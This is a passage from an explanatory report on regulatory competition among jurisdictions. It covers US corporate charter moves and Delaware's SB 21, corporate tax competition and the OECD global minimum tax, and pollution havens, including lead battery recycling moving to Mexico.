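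Romano answered that most states compete to keep the companies they have. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without learning enough about the company's value. Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive and hard to find. Delaware then let companies limit or remove careless directors' liability for damages, and by 1987 thirty-five states had changed their laws to reduce directors' exposure to lawsuits. According to official records and lawyers' commentaries in several of these states, the aim was to stop local companies from moving to Delaware. This is unusually direct evidence that governments were responding to a rival, not just copying a good idea during an insurance crisis they all faced.

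Even Kahan and Kamar's critics agree that Nevada is unusual in openly courting companies from other states. Michal Barzuza argued in 2012 that Nevada attracts a particular group of companies by protecting managers from lawsuits more than Delaware does. Barzuza and David Smith later found that Nevada companies corrected their published accounts more often than other companies did. Larry Ribstein offered a kinder explanation, that small companies choose Nevada to avoid the cost of frivolous suits.

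In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argued that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government. Congress or federal regulators take over big issues or threaten to, and people in Delaware know it. This pressure can stop a race to the bottom, because a state that goes too far may lose control of the issue.

Federal securities law sets a floor for companies that sell shares to the public. They must publish their accounts, follow federal rules on fraud and takeover bids, and, since the Enron scandal, appoint more independent directors. This is a market-access rule, which binds everyone who sells in a jurisdiction wherever they are based, so a company cannot avoid it by incorporating in Nevada. Romano doubts that the floor helps much, and reads the evidence as showing that federal securities law had either no significant effect on share values or a negative one. The floor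 also does little for people dealing with a business that has one private owner, as an AI-run enterprise might, because such a business has no public shareholders to inform.

### Texas, Nevada and Delaware's reply

In early 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted Elon Musk. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June. Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed the ruling, but by then other companies had begun to leave.

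Texas opened a business court in September 2024 and changed its company law in 2025 to give directors more protection from lawsuits. A Texas company can now require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its shares before they sue on its behalf. Tesla and other companies have adopted this rule, according to the website Reincorporation Tracker. When Tesla reincorporated in Texas, 3 percent of its stock was worth about $17 billion. Nevada also expanded its protections for directors and officers, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

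Delaware responded by passing SB 21 in March 2025. When a controlling shareholder sells something to the company, other shareholders might sue, claiming that the price was unfair. SB 21 protects the controlling shareholder and the directors from such suits if either the other shareholders or an informed committee of directors with no stake in the deal approved it, though some deals need both approvals. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) describes these conditions. The law also limits shareholders' demands to see company records, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026). The law firm Potter Anderson, which defended SB 21 in court for the state, reports that the legislature passed it amid concern that companies might leave, and that officials stressed the need to protect the state's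 revenue from charters.

Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after the company made a $117 million purchase in a deal with its controlling shareholder. He argued that the law took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery and wiped out claims shareholders already had. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the law covers past deals unless someone had sued by February 17, 2025. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on February 27, 2026. Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the law as restoring predictability after court decisions that had made such deals riskier, which would mean that Delaware gave up protection its courts had only recently added.

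Few public companies have left Delaware so far. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counted 33 worth at least $250 million that moved their charters out of the state between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, while five moved in. The main US exchanges listed 3,579 American companies of that size. Even if only half of them had Delaware charters, fewer than 2 percent left. But the pace has picked up. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America*, which includes companies leaving other states, counted 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada by the middle of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025.

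In six of the twelve companies that left Delaware in early 2026, one shareholder had more than a third of the votes. At Dell, Michael Dell had 78 percent. Winter's argument is weakest for these companies. But shareholders at FirstCash, where the largest holder had 11 percent, also approved a move to Texas, and those at Archer Aviation rejected one. Exxon Mobil, chartered in New Jersey since 1882, moved its charter to Texas in July after 71 percent of shareholders voted in favour. Walter (2026), in *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*, notes that the two main firms that advise investors on voting had opposed the move because it would make suing harder.

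It is hard to tell from share prices whether these moves hurt investors. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* found no detectable average effect among 47 companies that moved recently. But if a typical share moves by 2.5 percent on an ordinary day, an average over 47 companies has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a loss of half a percent.

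New companies still mostly choose Delaware. Analysis Group found that Delaware's share of larger companies selling stock to the public for the first time rose from 77 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Its share by market value was only 7 percent, because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

Texas may also become less attractive. In November 2026 its voters elected a Democratic governor and replaced the three judges who hear appeals from the business court. The columnist Justin Fox argues in Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) that this strengthens Delaware's position. He cites Romano's old argument that a state as dependent on charter revenue as Delaware cannot afford to betray the companies that pay it. Texas earns very little from charters, so it would lose little revenue if it turned against companies, as New Jersey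 did in 1913.

### Who lost protection

Few companies have moved their charters in response to rule changes, but those moves were enough to alarm Delaware, because a handful of large companies can pay a lot in fees and others might follow. There is strong evidence that states respond to one another, both in the 1980s laws on directors' liability and in SB 21. Since 2025 the response has also weakened shareholders' ability to sue. Over the longer period, it is unclear whether competition has helped or hurt shareholders, since share prices rose when companies changed states and Delaware resisted the harshest anti-takeover laws.

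It is much less clear that these states would prefer a common floor. Texas and Nevada gain companies by undercutting Delaware. Delaware might welcome a floor that stopped them, but it would lose a lot if Congress went further and replaced state charters with federal ones. In the example of East and West, each government cared about the protection because its own residents lost it. Most shareholders in Delaware companies live and vote in other states, so weaker shareholder rights mostly hurt people outside Delaware, while Delaware's residents receive the fees. Delaware therefore has a reason to favour managers even without a rival.

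Outside shareholders in companies with a controlling owner are the people most likely to have lost protection. Workers, customers and taxpayers have largely kept theirs, because labour, consumer and tax law depend on where a company does business. An AI-run company with one owner would have no outside shareholders to protect. Its charter would matter more to the people it might harm, because company law determines who may manage the company and whether those people can recover anything from its owner. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies concerns both questions.

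## Corporate tax rates and the 15 percent global minimum

A company that moves its charter from Delaware to Texas still owes tax wherever it does business. To pay less, it has to move its operations or report its profit somewhere with lower tax rates, which is partly why governments have cut theirs over the past four decades. But since 2024, dozens of countries have applied a minimum tax of 15 percent to the largest companies.

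### Rates fell but revenue did not

The statutory rate is the headline rate that the law sets for company profits. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018) reports that the global average rate fell by more than half between 1985 and 2018. The main official figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that also hosts tax negotiations with many others. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026) puts the average at 28.0 percent in 2000 and 21.5 percent in 2019. It has barely changed since, and was 21.2 percent in 2026.

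The OECD's *Statutory corporate income tax rates* covers 145 jurisdictions, of which 114 had a lower rate in 2025 than in 2000 and 16 had a higher one. The number with rates below 10 percent barely changed, going from 16 to 14, so the average fell mainly because ordinary countries cut their rates, not because more countries became tax havens. Some governments said openly that they were competing on tax. *Tax Competition*, by the economist Michael Devereux, recounts how Britain announced in 2010 that it wanted the most competitive corporation tax in the G20 group of large economies, and cut its rate from 28 to 20 percent over the next five years.

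Corporate tax revenue rose as a share of GDP while rates fell. It averaged 3.0 percent of GDP across 88 jurisdictions in 2016, up 0.3 points from 2000, according to the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. The OECD put the average at 3.5 percent across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, though the larger sample may account for part of the rise since 2016.

Revenue as a share of GDP is roughly the tax rate multiplied by taxable profit as a share of GDP. If a rate of 28 percent raised 2.7 percent of GDP in 2000, taxable profit was just under 10 percent of GDP. If a rate of 21.2 percent raised 3.5 percent of GDP in 2023, taxable profit was about 16.5 percent. These figures are rough because the averages cover different countries and few companies pay exactly the headline rate, but taxable profit must still have grown a lot relative to GDP.

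One reason is that governments broadened the tax base by removing deductions as they cut rates. In 1986, for example, the United States lowered its federal rate from 46 to 34 percent and abolished its investment tax credit. Base broadening probably explains less of what has happened recently. The OECD's *Tax Policy Reforms 2026* (2026) notes that measures to narrow the base have outnumbered measures to broaden it in every edition of that annual survey, although a count of measures does not reflect their size.

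Profits have also risen, which is the explanation Devereux suggests. And when the company rate is well below the top rate of income tax, a dentist or consultant has a reason to set up a company and leave the earnings in it. This raises corporate tax revenue but reduces income tax revenue by more.

Steady corporate tax revenue doesn't show that tax competition was harmless. A 28 percent rate on profits of 16.5 percent of GDP would have raised 4.6 percent of GDP, though the actual amount would have been lower because companies would have invested less and reported less profit at that rate.

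### Whether governments react to one another

Falling rates everywhere could also reflect a shared change of opinion about tax rather than competition. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) is the best-known attempt to distinguish the two explanations, and it covers 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. In its model, a multinational company decides how much capital to put in each country and, separately, where to report its profit. The first decision depends on the effective marginal tax rate, which is the tax rate, after deductions, on an investment that only just pays for itself. The second depends on the statutory rate. A government may therefore compete for capital by offering generous deductions and for reported profit by setting a low statutory rate.

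Devereux and colleagues found that countries reacted to one another's taxes on both measures, but only if they had no capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders. They attributed almost all of the predicted fall in rates to the removal of those controls. This fits a race better than a change of opinion, because a government that only admired its neighbour's tax policy could have copied it with the controls still in place. But a belief in free markets may lead a government both to abolish capital controls and to cut taxes, a problem Devereux warns about in his later survey.

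The main contrary evidence comes from the United States. Chirinko and Wilson (2017), in *Tax Competition among U.S. States*, used data on 48 states from 1965 to 2006. Like most earlier researchers, they found at first that states moved their taxes in the same direction as their rivals. The result reversed when they allowed for reactions that take several years and for national events, such as recessions, that affect some states more than others. When other states raised their investment tax credits by one point, a state cut its own by about 0.6 points. For the corporate tax rate, the cut was about 0.2 points, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

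Chirinko and Wilson describe this as a seesaw. Suppose Illinois raises its tax on capital and some capital moves to Wisconsin, where incomes rise. If people in Wisconsin would rather have more money to spend than more public services, the state can use the windfall to cut its tax. If Illinois cuts its tax instead, Wisconsin loses capital and has to raise its own. On this view, rates fell because the states all faced similar pressures at the same time, and a ban on tax competition would do little to stop the decline.

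The seesaw result held up with different control variables and different measures of which states compete. But it doesn't show that rates are at the right level, because each government still ignores what its rivals would gain if it raised its own tax, whichever way they respond.

US states may also be a poor guide to how countries behave. *How significant are fiscal interactions in federations?*, which pools many earlier studies, finds that nations and towns react to one another more strongly than states and provinces do. It also finds that governments respond to competition for capital and, less strongly, to voters who compare taxes with those next door. *Corporate tax competition* (Heimberger 2021) combines 604 estimates from 33 studies and concludes that competition is real, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on method, including how researchers decide which countries count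 as rivals. Governments probably do react to one another, but it is hard to say how much of the fall in rates this explains.

### Moving profit without moving the business

Suppose a German group earns €100 million a year from software that its engineers in Munich wrote. At a tax rate of about 30 percent, it owes about €30 million. The group then transfers the software patent to an affiliate in a country that taxes profit at 5 percent, and the German company pays the affiliate €80 million a year in royalties.

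Germany now taxes only the remaining €20 million and collects €6 million, which is €24 million less than before. The low-tax country collects €4 million on the royalties. The group's total tax bill has fallen from €30 million to €10 million, although its engineers and customers have not moved.

Tax law tries to limit this by requiring the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed on. For a tonne of copper, officials can look up the price. But no unrelated company rents this patent, so they can't easily show that the royalty should have been €40 million. Heckemeyer and Overesch combined the results of earlier studies and found that prices and licences within a group matter more for profit shifting than loans do. They estimated that a subsidiary's reported profit falls by about 0.8 percent for each percentage point of extra tax, so a ten-point difference would shift about 8 percent.

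Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman arrived at a much larger figure by comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones. If local firms in a tax haven make 40 cents of profit for every dollar they pay in wages, and foreign-owned affiliates make $4, the method treats most of the difference as profit that the foreign groups earned elsewhere. In the version of their paper published in 2022, they estimated that multinationals shift 36 percent of their profits to tax havens, and that US groups shift twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings. In an earlier version, they calculated that if every country had the same effective tax rate, and total profits and investment stayed the same, reported profits would rise by about 15 percent in high-tax EU countries and 10 percent in the United States, and fall by 60 percent in today's havens.

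The Tax Foundation objected that the estimate confuses evasion with ordinary tax competition between developed countries. This is mostly a dispute about what to call the shifting, since the German treasury loses the same €24 million either way. A more serious objection is that some of the unusually high profit in havens may be earned there rather than shifted in. A drug company's laboratory in Ireland, for example, may be more profitable than an Irish bakery. Tørsløv and colleagues can reply that multinationals are not more profitable than local firms outside the havens, as the EU Tax Observatory's summary of their work explains. But companies that shift profit out of a country will look unprofitable there, and they may deliberately place their most lucrative activities in havens.

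The estimate also relies on data from before several reforms. Writing for the Cato Institute, Michel argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026) that profit shifting has declined over the past decade. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) partly supports him, finding that profits in low-tax investment hubs are still out of line with the staff and physical assets there, but by less than at earlier peaks. Even if the true share is half of 36 percent, companies can still move profits on paper far more easily than they can move factories.

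### Whether workers now pay more of the tax

Broad figures don't show that governments have shifted taxes from companies to wages, as one might expect if capital can leave and workers mostly can't. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports from OECD data that corporate tax made up an average of 12.3 percent of all tax revenue in 2000, and other OECD figures put it at 17.3 percent in 2023. In high-income countries, which have the largest welfare states, the increase was only about 2 percentage points.

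But companies now earn a larger share of national income, so their share of the tax bill can grow even as they pay less on each euro of profit. Tørsløv and colleagues add that official statistics in high-tax countries understate the rise in the share going to corporate capital, because some of the profit is recorded in tax havens.

The company that pays a corporate tax may not bear its cost. In the basic model, a small country that taxes mobile capital mostly hurts its own residents, because capital leaves and wages fall. Devereux points out that this changes when a company earns more than an ordinary return, for instance from a famous brand or a valuable patent. A tax on that extra profit falls mainly on the owners, who may live abroad. A tax cut may therefore help local workers when it applies to an ordinary factory, but it mostly helps shareholders when it applies to a software monopoly's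 extra profit.

Recent changes in other taxes are mixed. In 2025 Belgium introduced a 10 percent tax on capital gains from financial assets, and Britain and France raised taxes on investment income. Governments raised social security contributions about as often as they cut them. They also gave tax breaks to workers who can choose which country to work in. Finland, for example, lowered a special flat tax for highly paid newcomers from 32 to 25 percent, according to the OECD. Governments seem to be lowering taxes for anyone who might go elsewhere, rather than generally shifting taxes from capital to labour.

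### How the minimum tax works

In 2021, most of the roughly 140 countries in the OECD's tax negotiations agreed on a global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two. It applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Each group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country where it operates. Where the rate is below 15 percent, a top-up tax makes up the difference.

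The rules also set out who collects the top-up tax, according to the tax news site RegFollower. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group's parent company is based may collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

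The German group has €80 million of profit in its low-tax affiliate. The table shows what happens if the low-tax country chooses different rates and Germany collects any top-up.

| Rate in the low-tax country | Revenue there | Top-up paid to Germany | Total tax on the €80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | €0 | €12 million | €12 million |
| 5 percent | €4 million | €8 million | €12 million |
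| 15 percent | €12 million | €0 | €12 million |

If the country cuts its rate from 5 percent to zero, it gives up €4 million and the group saves nothing. If it raises the rate to 15 percent, it gains €8 million and the group pays no more than before. So the country no longer has a reason to undercut others by taxing below 15 percent, at least for groups of this size.

This design also avoids a problem with ordinary tax agreements. Eichner and Pethig found that countries tend to leave such agreements to undercut the remaining members. Under the global minimum, a country that stays out loses the revenue to another country.

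But profit shifting still saves the group money. It owes €6 million in Germany and €12 million on the affiliate's profit, a total of €18 million. That is more than €10 million but much less than the €30 million it would owe if all the profit stayed in Germany.

The rules also exempt some profit in proportion to a company's payroll and physical assets in the country. If the affiliate had enough staff and buildings to exempt €20 million, the top-up on the remaining €60 million would be €6 million instead of €8 million. An affiliate that only holds a patent gets almost no exemption. An AI-run enterprise with few employees would not get much either, unless it owned its servers. For now, such businesses are far below the €750 million threshold, so the minimum tax does not apply to them unless they belong to a larger group.

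In July 2026, the OECD estimated that the 15 percent global minimum tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent and raise corporate tax revenue worldwide by 3 to 5 percent a year. It expects differences in effective tax rates between jurisdictions to shrink by 19 to 25 percent. In 2024, the tax's first year, there was no statistically significant fall in investment or employment at the companies affected.

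Michel reports OECD figures that put early revenue from the minimum tax at €79 billion to €109 billion for 2024, about a third of what the organisation had projected in 2023. He rightly argues that one year is too short to see any effect on investment, which he expects to fall by about 8 percent. But he derives the 8 percent from an increase of only 1.7 points in effective tax rates, which assumes that companies are very sensitive to tax.

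### The exemption for American groups

The United States has not adopted the tax. On January 5, 2026, the countries in the negotiations accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempts groups with a US parent from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later (EY, *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two*, 2026). Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified on that date, according to the accounting firm RSM (2026). US groups still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad, and Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, notes that the arrangement does not exempt them for 2024 and 2025.

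If the software group were American, it would still pay 15 percent in a low-tax country with a domestic top-up tax. If the country had no such tax, no other country could add a top-up, and the low rate would become attractive again. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at only 12.6 percent, because companies can deduct 40 percent of that income before applying the 21 percent federal rate. The US rules also pool income from different countries, so credits for high taxes paid in Germany can offset the US tax on profits in a haven.

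Michel doubts that the exemption has weakened the minimum tax much, because US groups already faced the US version. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, are more pessimistic but still prefer the arrangement to losing the tax. A lot depends on whether low-tax countries keep their domestic top-up taxes. RegFollower reports that the OECD has promised to review the system by 2029 and look for new profit shifting.

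The OECD's March 2026 list includes 37 jurisdictions whose minimum tax laws took effect in 2024, among them Ireland, Luxembourg, Barbados and the Bahamas. Another 17 have had laws in effect since 2025, including Singapore, Hong Kong, Jersey and the United Arab Emirates. Four EU members have deferred the tax, and China, India and the Cayman Islands were not on the list. In August, Michel counted about 55 jurisdictions with a minimum tax.

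### What governments can still offer

Countries can still compete on tax rates above 15 percent. Germany has legislated cuts that will take its overall rate from about 30 to 25 percent by 2032, and Portugal is going from 20 to 17 percent. But these cuts are exceptions. In 2025 five jurisdictions, including South Korea and France, raised their standard rates, most because they needed the money. Average rates had stopped falling by about 2020, before countries agreed on the minimum tax, so the tax can't be what first halted the decline.

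Tax competition has moved to targeted credits and deductions, which the OECD says governments increasingly use instead of lower rates to treat companies more favourably. The minimum tax rules particularly encourage refundable credits, which the government pays out in cash if a company owes too little tax to use them.

Suppose a company has €100 million of profit and owes €15 million of tax, and its government wants to give it €10 million. If the government cuts the tax to €5 million, the effective rate falls to 5 percent and the company owes a €10 million top-up, which cancels the benefit. If the government instead gives a qualifying refundable credit, the €10 million counts as extra income. The company then has €110 million of income and €15 million of tax, an effective rate of 13.6 percent. It owes a top-up of €1.5 million and keeps €8.5 million.

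In response, Israel introduced a refundable research credit designed to fit the OECD rules, and Ireland raised its research credit from 30 to 35 percent. The January package went further by adding special protection for incentives tied to real activity, as the law firm Weil describes in *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*. Credits like these are better than a low rate on royalties in one respect, because the company usually has to do some research or build something to get them. But they still cost the treasury money it could have spent on residents, as do tax breaks for data centres.

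Governments can also compete by being lenient. Devereux describes how they began to compete on anti-avoidance rules and on special low rates for income from patents. A government may even help its own multinationals avoid tax in other countries, since those countries lose the revenue.

### How corporate tax does on the four tests

Reported profit clearly responds to tax, though economists disagree about how much of it moves between jurisdictions. Governments have probably responded to one another too, although the US states are a counterexample. Until about 2020, governments mostly responded by lowering rates. Since then, headline rates have held steady while credits and deductions have grown.

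Support for a common floor is easier to see in corporate tax than in charters, because more than 50 jurisdictions have written one into law. But a jurisdiction can adopt the floor without supporting it. Once Germany can collect a top-up tax on profits earned in Barbados, Barbados gains by collecting the tax itself, even if it would rather have kept its low-tax advantage. The high-tax countries that negotiated the floor are better evidence of support, though they could not get the United States to accept the same rules.

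Competition over corporate tax has mainly reduced what governments collect from each euro of profit. It has not exhausted public revenue, so it has not by itself forced cuts to welfare. The reduction would matter more if AI shifted income from wages to profits, because governments would then need to collect more from the companies that can most easily move their profits. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, notes that companies may shift AI profits across borders where tax and reporting rules are weak.

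## Polluting factories and weak environmental rules

A company can move its profit abroad by signing a licence, but it has to move its smelter to escape a limit on lead in the air. Moving a smelter is slow and expensive, and environmental rules are only one of many factors in where a company builds. Economists use the term "pollution haven" for a place that attracts polluting production because its environmental rules are weak.

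People who worry about pollution havens often claim both that strict rules push some production to places with weaker rules and that governments respond by weakening their own rules or not tightening them. The first claim can be true without the second, because a government may accept the loss of some dirty plants in exchange for cleaner air.

### Why early studies found little

By the mid-1990s economists had been looking for pollution havens for years without much success. Jaffe and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, surveyed research on exports, trade and plant location. The estimated effects of regulation were small, statistically insignificant or dependent on the method. One possible reason is that pollution control was cheap for most firms, at about 2 percent of American industry's costs, while wages differed between countries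 by far more.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) gives another reason, which is that researchers measured strictness badly. They usually used an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of its value added, which is roughly its sales minus the cost of materials. Suppose an industry makes two metals, each with a value added of $100 million. Makers of the cleaner metal spend $2 million on pollution control and makers of the dirtier one $10 million, so the industry spends 6 percent of its value added. A new rule raises these costs to $3 million and $15 million, and production of the dirtier metal moves abroad. The industry now spends only 3 percent. A researcher would see this share fall while imports rose, and might conclude that strict rules keep industry at home.

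To avoid this problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's pollution control costs from where dirty industries were located within the United States. They studied US trade with Mexico and Canada in 132 industries from 1977 to 1986. A 1 percent rise in pollution control costs increased net imports by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. Without the correction, the estimates were 0.2 and 0.4 percent. For the average industry, the extra net imports equalled 10 percent of the growth in trade over the period, so most of that growth had other causes.

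### Counties with dirty air

The US Clean Air Act made a better test possible because its rules differ between neighbouring counties. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on several air pollutants. In a county where the air exceeds a limit, plants that emit the pollutant face stricter rules than they would in a county with cleaner air. They must install advanced equipment when they make large investments, and since 1977 a company that adds emissions has had to arrange a bigger cut elsewhere in the county.

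*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) used 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987 to compare polluting plants with others in the same county. If a steel mill near Pittsburgh cut jobs but a clothing factory in the same county did not, pollution rules would be a likelier cause than a recession, which could have led both to cut jobs.

Over 15 years, polluting industries in the dirty-air counties lost about 590,000 jobs, or 3.4 percent of all manufacturing jobs, relative to the same industries in cleaner counties. The margin of error runs from about 120,000 to almost 1.1 million jobs.

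The country may have lost far fewer jobs. If a company moves 100 jobs from a dirty-air county to a clean one, the first county loses 100 and the second gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200 even though every job is still in the United States. Greenstone doubted that all the jobs had moved this way, because steel and paper mills are expensive to relocate and a county with clean air today might exceed the limit later.

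Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, questioned the timing of the job losses. Greenstone had worked out each county's early status from pollution readings, but until 1978 the EPA classified whole regions of several counties. Using the official classifications, Cropper and colleagues found no significant effect on employment between 1969 and 1976, but a relative loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988.

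Congress had made the rules for new plants stricter, and the EPA had begun to classify counties individually. Individual classification cut the number of counties over the limit for airborne particles from 2,069 to 433, so companies had many more lightly regulated places to choose from. Production may therefore move more when a strict rule covers only a few places, though the data cannot separate this effect from that of the stricter rules for new plants.

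### Production that left the country

*U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006) examined whether companies also moved production abroad. It followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999, some with many plants in counties with dirty air and others with few. The Clean Air Act led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The added foreign assets equaled only about 0.6 percent of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries.

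The heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, which suggests they were not mainly looking for weak rules. But some companies could avoid the strict rules by moving to another American county. Hanna points out that equally strict rules nationwide might have sent more production abroad.

The clearest case of polluting work moving to a poorer country is the recycling of car batteries. Recyclers break up the batteries and melt down the lead, some of which escapes into the air. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on airborne lead from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

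Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, measured the effects of the new limit in the United States and Mexico. Airborne lead near the affected American plants fell by 44 percent relative to places that already met the limit. American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants rose by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 percent in the five years before, while in similar Mexican industries it fell slightly.

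Tanaka and colleagues then compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. Before the American rule changed, 9.5 percent of babies weighed less than 2.5 kilograms at birth. Afterwards, the share rose by 2 percentage points more near the plants than farther away. The harm was concentrated among mothers who used Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families. For them the share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8 percent. The study found no clear effect on births in private hospitals or other public ones.

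Nobody systematically measured airborne lead near these plants, so the study cannot show directly that the air got worse. But it compares mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, which makes other explanations less likely.

Battery recycling is unusual because its emissions are expensive to control, yet old batteries and recycled lead are easy to transport. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that industries with high pollution control costs tend to be hard to move. This may be why the average effect across all industries is small even though the effect on battery recycling was large.

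Production moved because the United States tightened its rules, not because Mexico weakened its own to win this business. Mexico kept its air standard unchanged, and in January 2015, after reports about the dangers of battery recycling, it introduced a new rule on emissions from lead recyclers. By then, families near the plants had lived with the extra recycling for six years.

### Cleaner factories

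American factories pollute much less than they used to, and most of the improvement did not come from sending dirty production abroad. *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect* (Levinson, 2014) reports that manufacturing output grew by 35 percent between 1990 and 2008, while emissions of six major air pollutants fell by 52 to 69 percent. Factories could have cut emissions by making fewer dirty goods or by making the same goods more cleanly.

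Sulphur dioxide emissions from factories fell by 65 percent between 1990 and 2008. They would have risen by 23 percent if every industry had polluted as much per dollar of output in 2008 as it did in 1990. For the six pollutants, Levinson attributes more than 90 percent of the fall in pollution per dollar of output to cleaner production.

An industry can also look cleaner because it has stopped making its dirtiest products and buys them from abroad. *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2015) reduced this problem by dividing manufacturing into 1,440 products instead of about 450 industries, and also found that cleaner production explained almost all of the decline.

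Shapiro and Walker then used a model to estimate the cost that regulation imposed on polluting. Between 1990 and 2008, the cost more than doubled for the regulated pollutants but barely changed for carbon dioxide, which the rules did not cover. They concluded that regulation caused most of the fall in emissions. A government has less reason to weaken its rules if it expects factories to install filters than if it expects them to leave.

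### Whether states copy weak rules

Before 1970 the federal government mostly left air pollution regulation to the states, and Greenstone notes that few thought strict rules were in their interest. They may have feared losing factories, but they may also have cared little about smoke that drifted into the next state, or their voters may have had other priorities.

*Chasing the Smokestack* (Fredriksson, List and Millimet, 2003) reports evidence of considerable interaction between governments, but notes that researchers have usually studied one policy at a time. If a state responds to its neighbour's weak smoke limit by cutting taxes, a study of smoke limits alone will miss the tax cut.

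States can also follow one another towards stricter rules. In 2002 Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that states followed neighbours with stricter rules more than neighbours with weaker ones, the reverse of a race to the bottom. But in 2006 Neal Woods found signs of such a race in how states enforced strip-mining rules. States that were stricter than their competitors tended to relax enforcement, while more lenient states did not become stricter.

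A race to the bottom could show up in enforcement, because a state can keep a strict pollution limit and send fewer inspectors. But the states that face the most competition for investment are no more likely than others to behave as the theory of a race predicts, as they should be if competition were driving states to weaken enforcement.

Overall, states clearly watch one another, but there is little sign of a general weakening of rules or enforcement. These studies cover a period when federal law already limited how lax a state could be, however, so they cannot show what states would do without that limit. They also measure changes in rules or enforcement, which makes it hard to detect when a state decides against tightening a rule for fear of losing a factory.

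### The California effect

Competition for customers can make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had bad smog and a large car market, and federal law let it set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell there. Other states later gained the right to adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress brought the national limits closer to them.

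If a cleaner engine adds $100 to the cost of a car, and making separate versions for strict and lenient states adds $150, the carmaker will put the cleaner engine in every car. It then has a reason to support strict limits everywhere, because they would force competitors that sell only in lenient states to pay the extra $100 too. In the 1980s, German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe.

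A carmaker can avoid a Californian limit on paint-shop fumes by moving its factory to Nevada, but it cannot avoid an exhaust limit on new cars that way, because the exhaust limit is a market-access rule. An inspector can test a finished car's exhaust anywhere, but the car doesn't show how much solvent the paint shop released. A company with ten factories can also clean up the one in California and leave the other nine as they are. The California effect is therefore much weaker for rules about how goods are made, which are the ones that give companies a reason to move.

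A jurisdiction also needs a large market for its strict rules to spread. If Vermont alone had set strict exhaust limits, carmakers might have stopped selling there. The European Union's market is big enough that its product rules can change what companies sell elsewhere. People call this the Brussels effect, and it may apply to the EU's AI safety rules.

California's influence also depends on Washington, because the state needs federal permission to set its own car standards. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked permission for California's plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars, and the state sued.

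### The European carbon border levy

The European Union requires heavy industry to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. A steelmaker could avoid this cost by making its steel in Turkey and shipping it to Germany. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is meant to prevent that by charging importers for the emissions from producing steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity.

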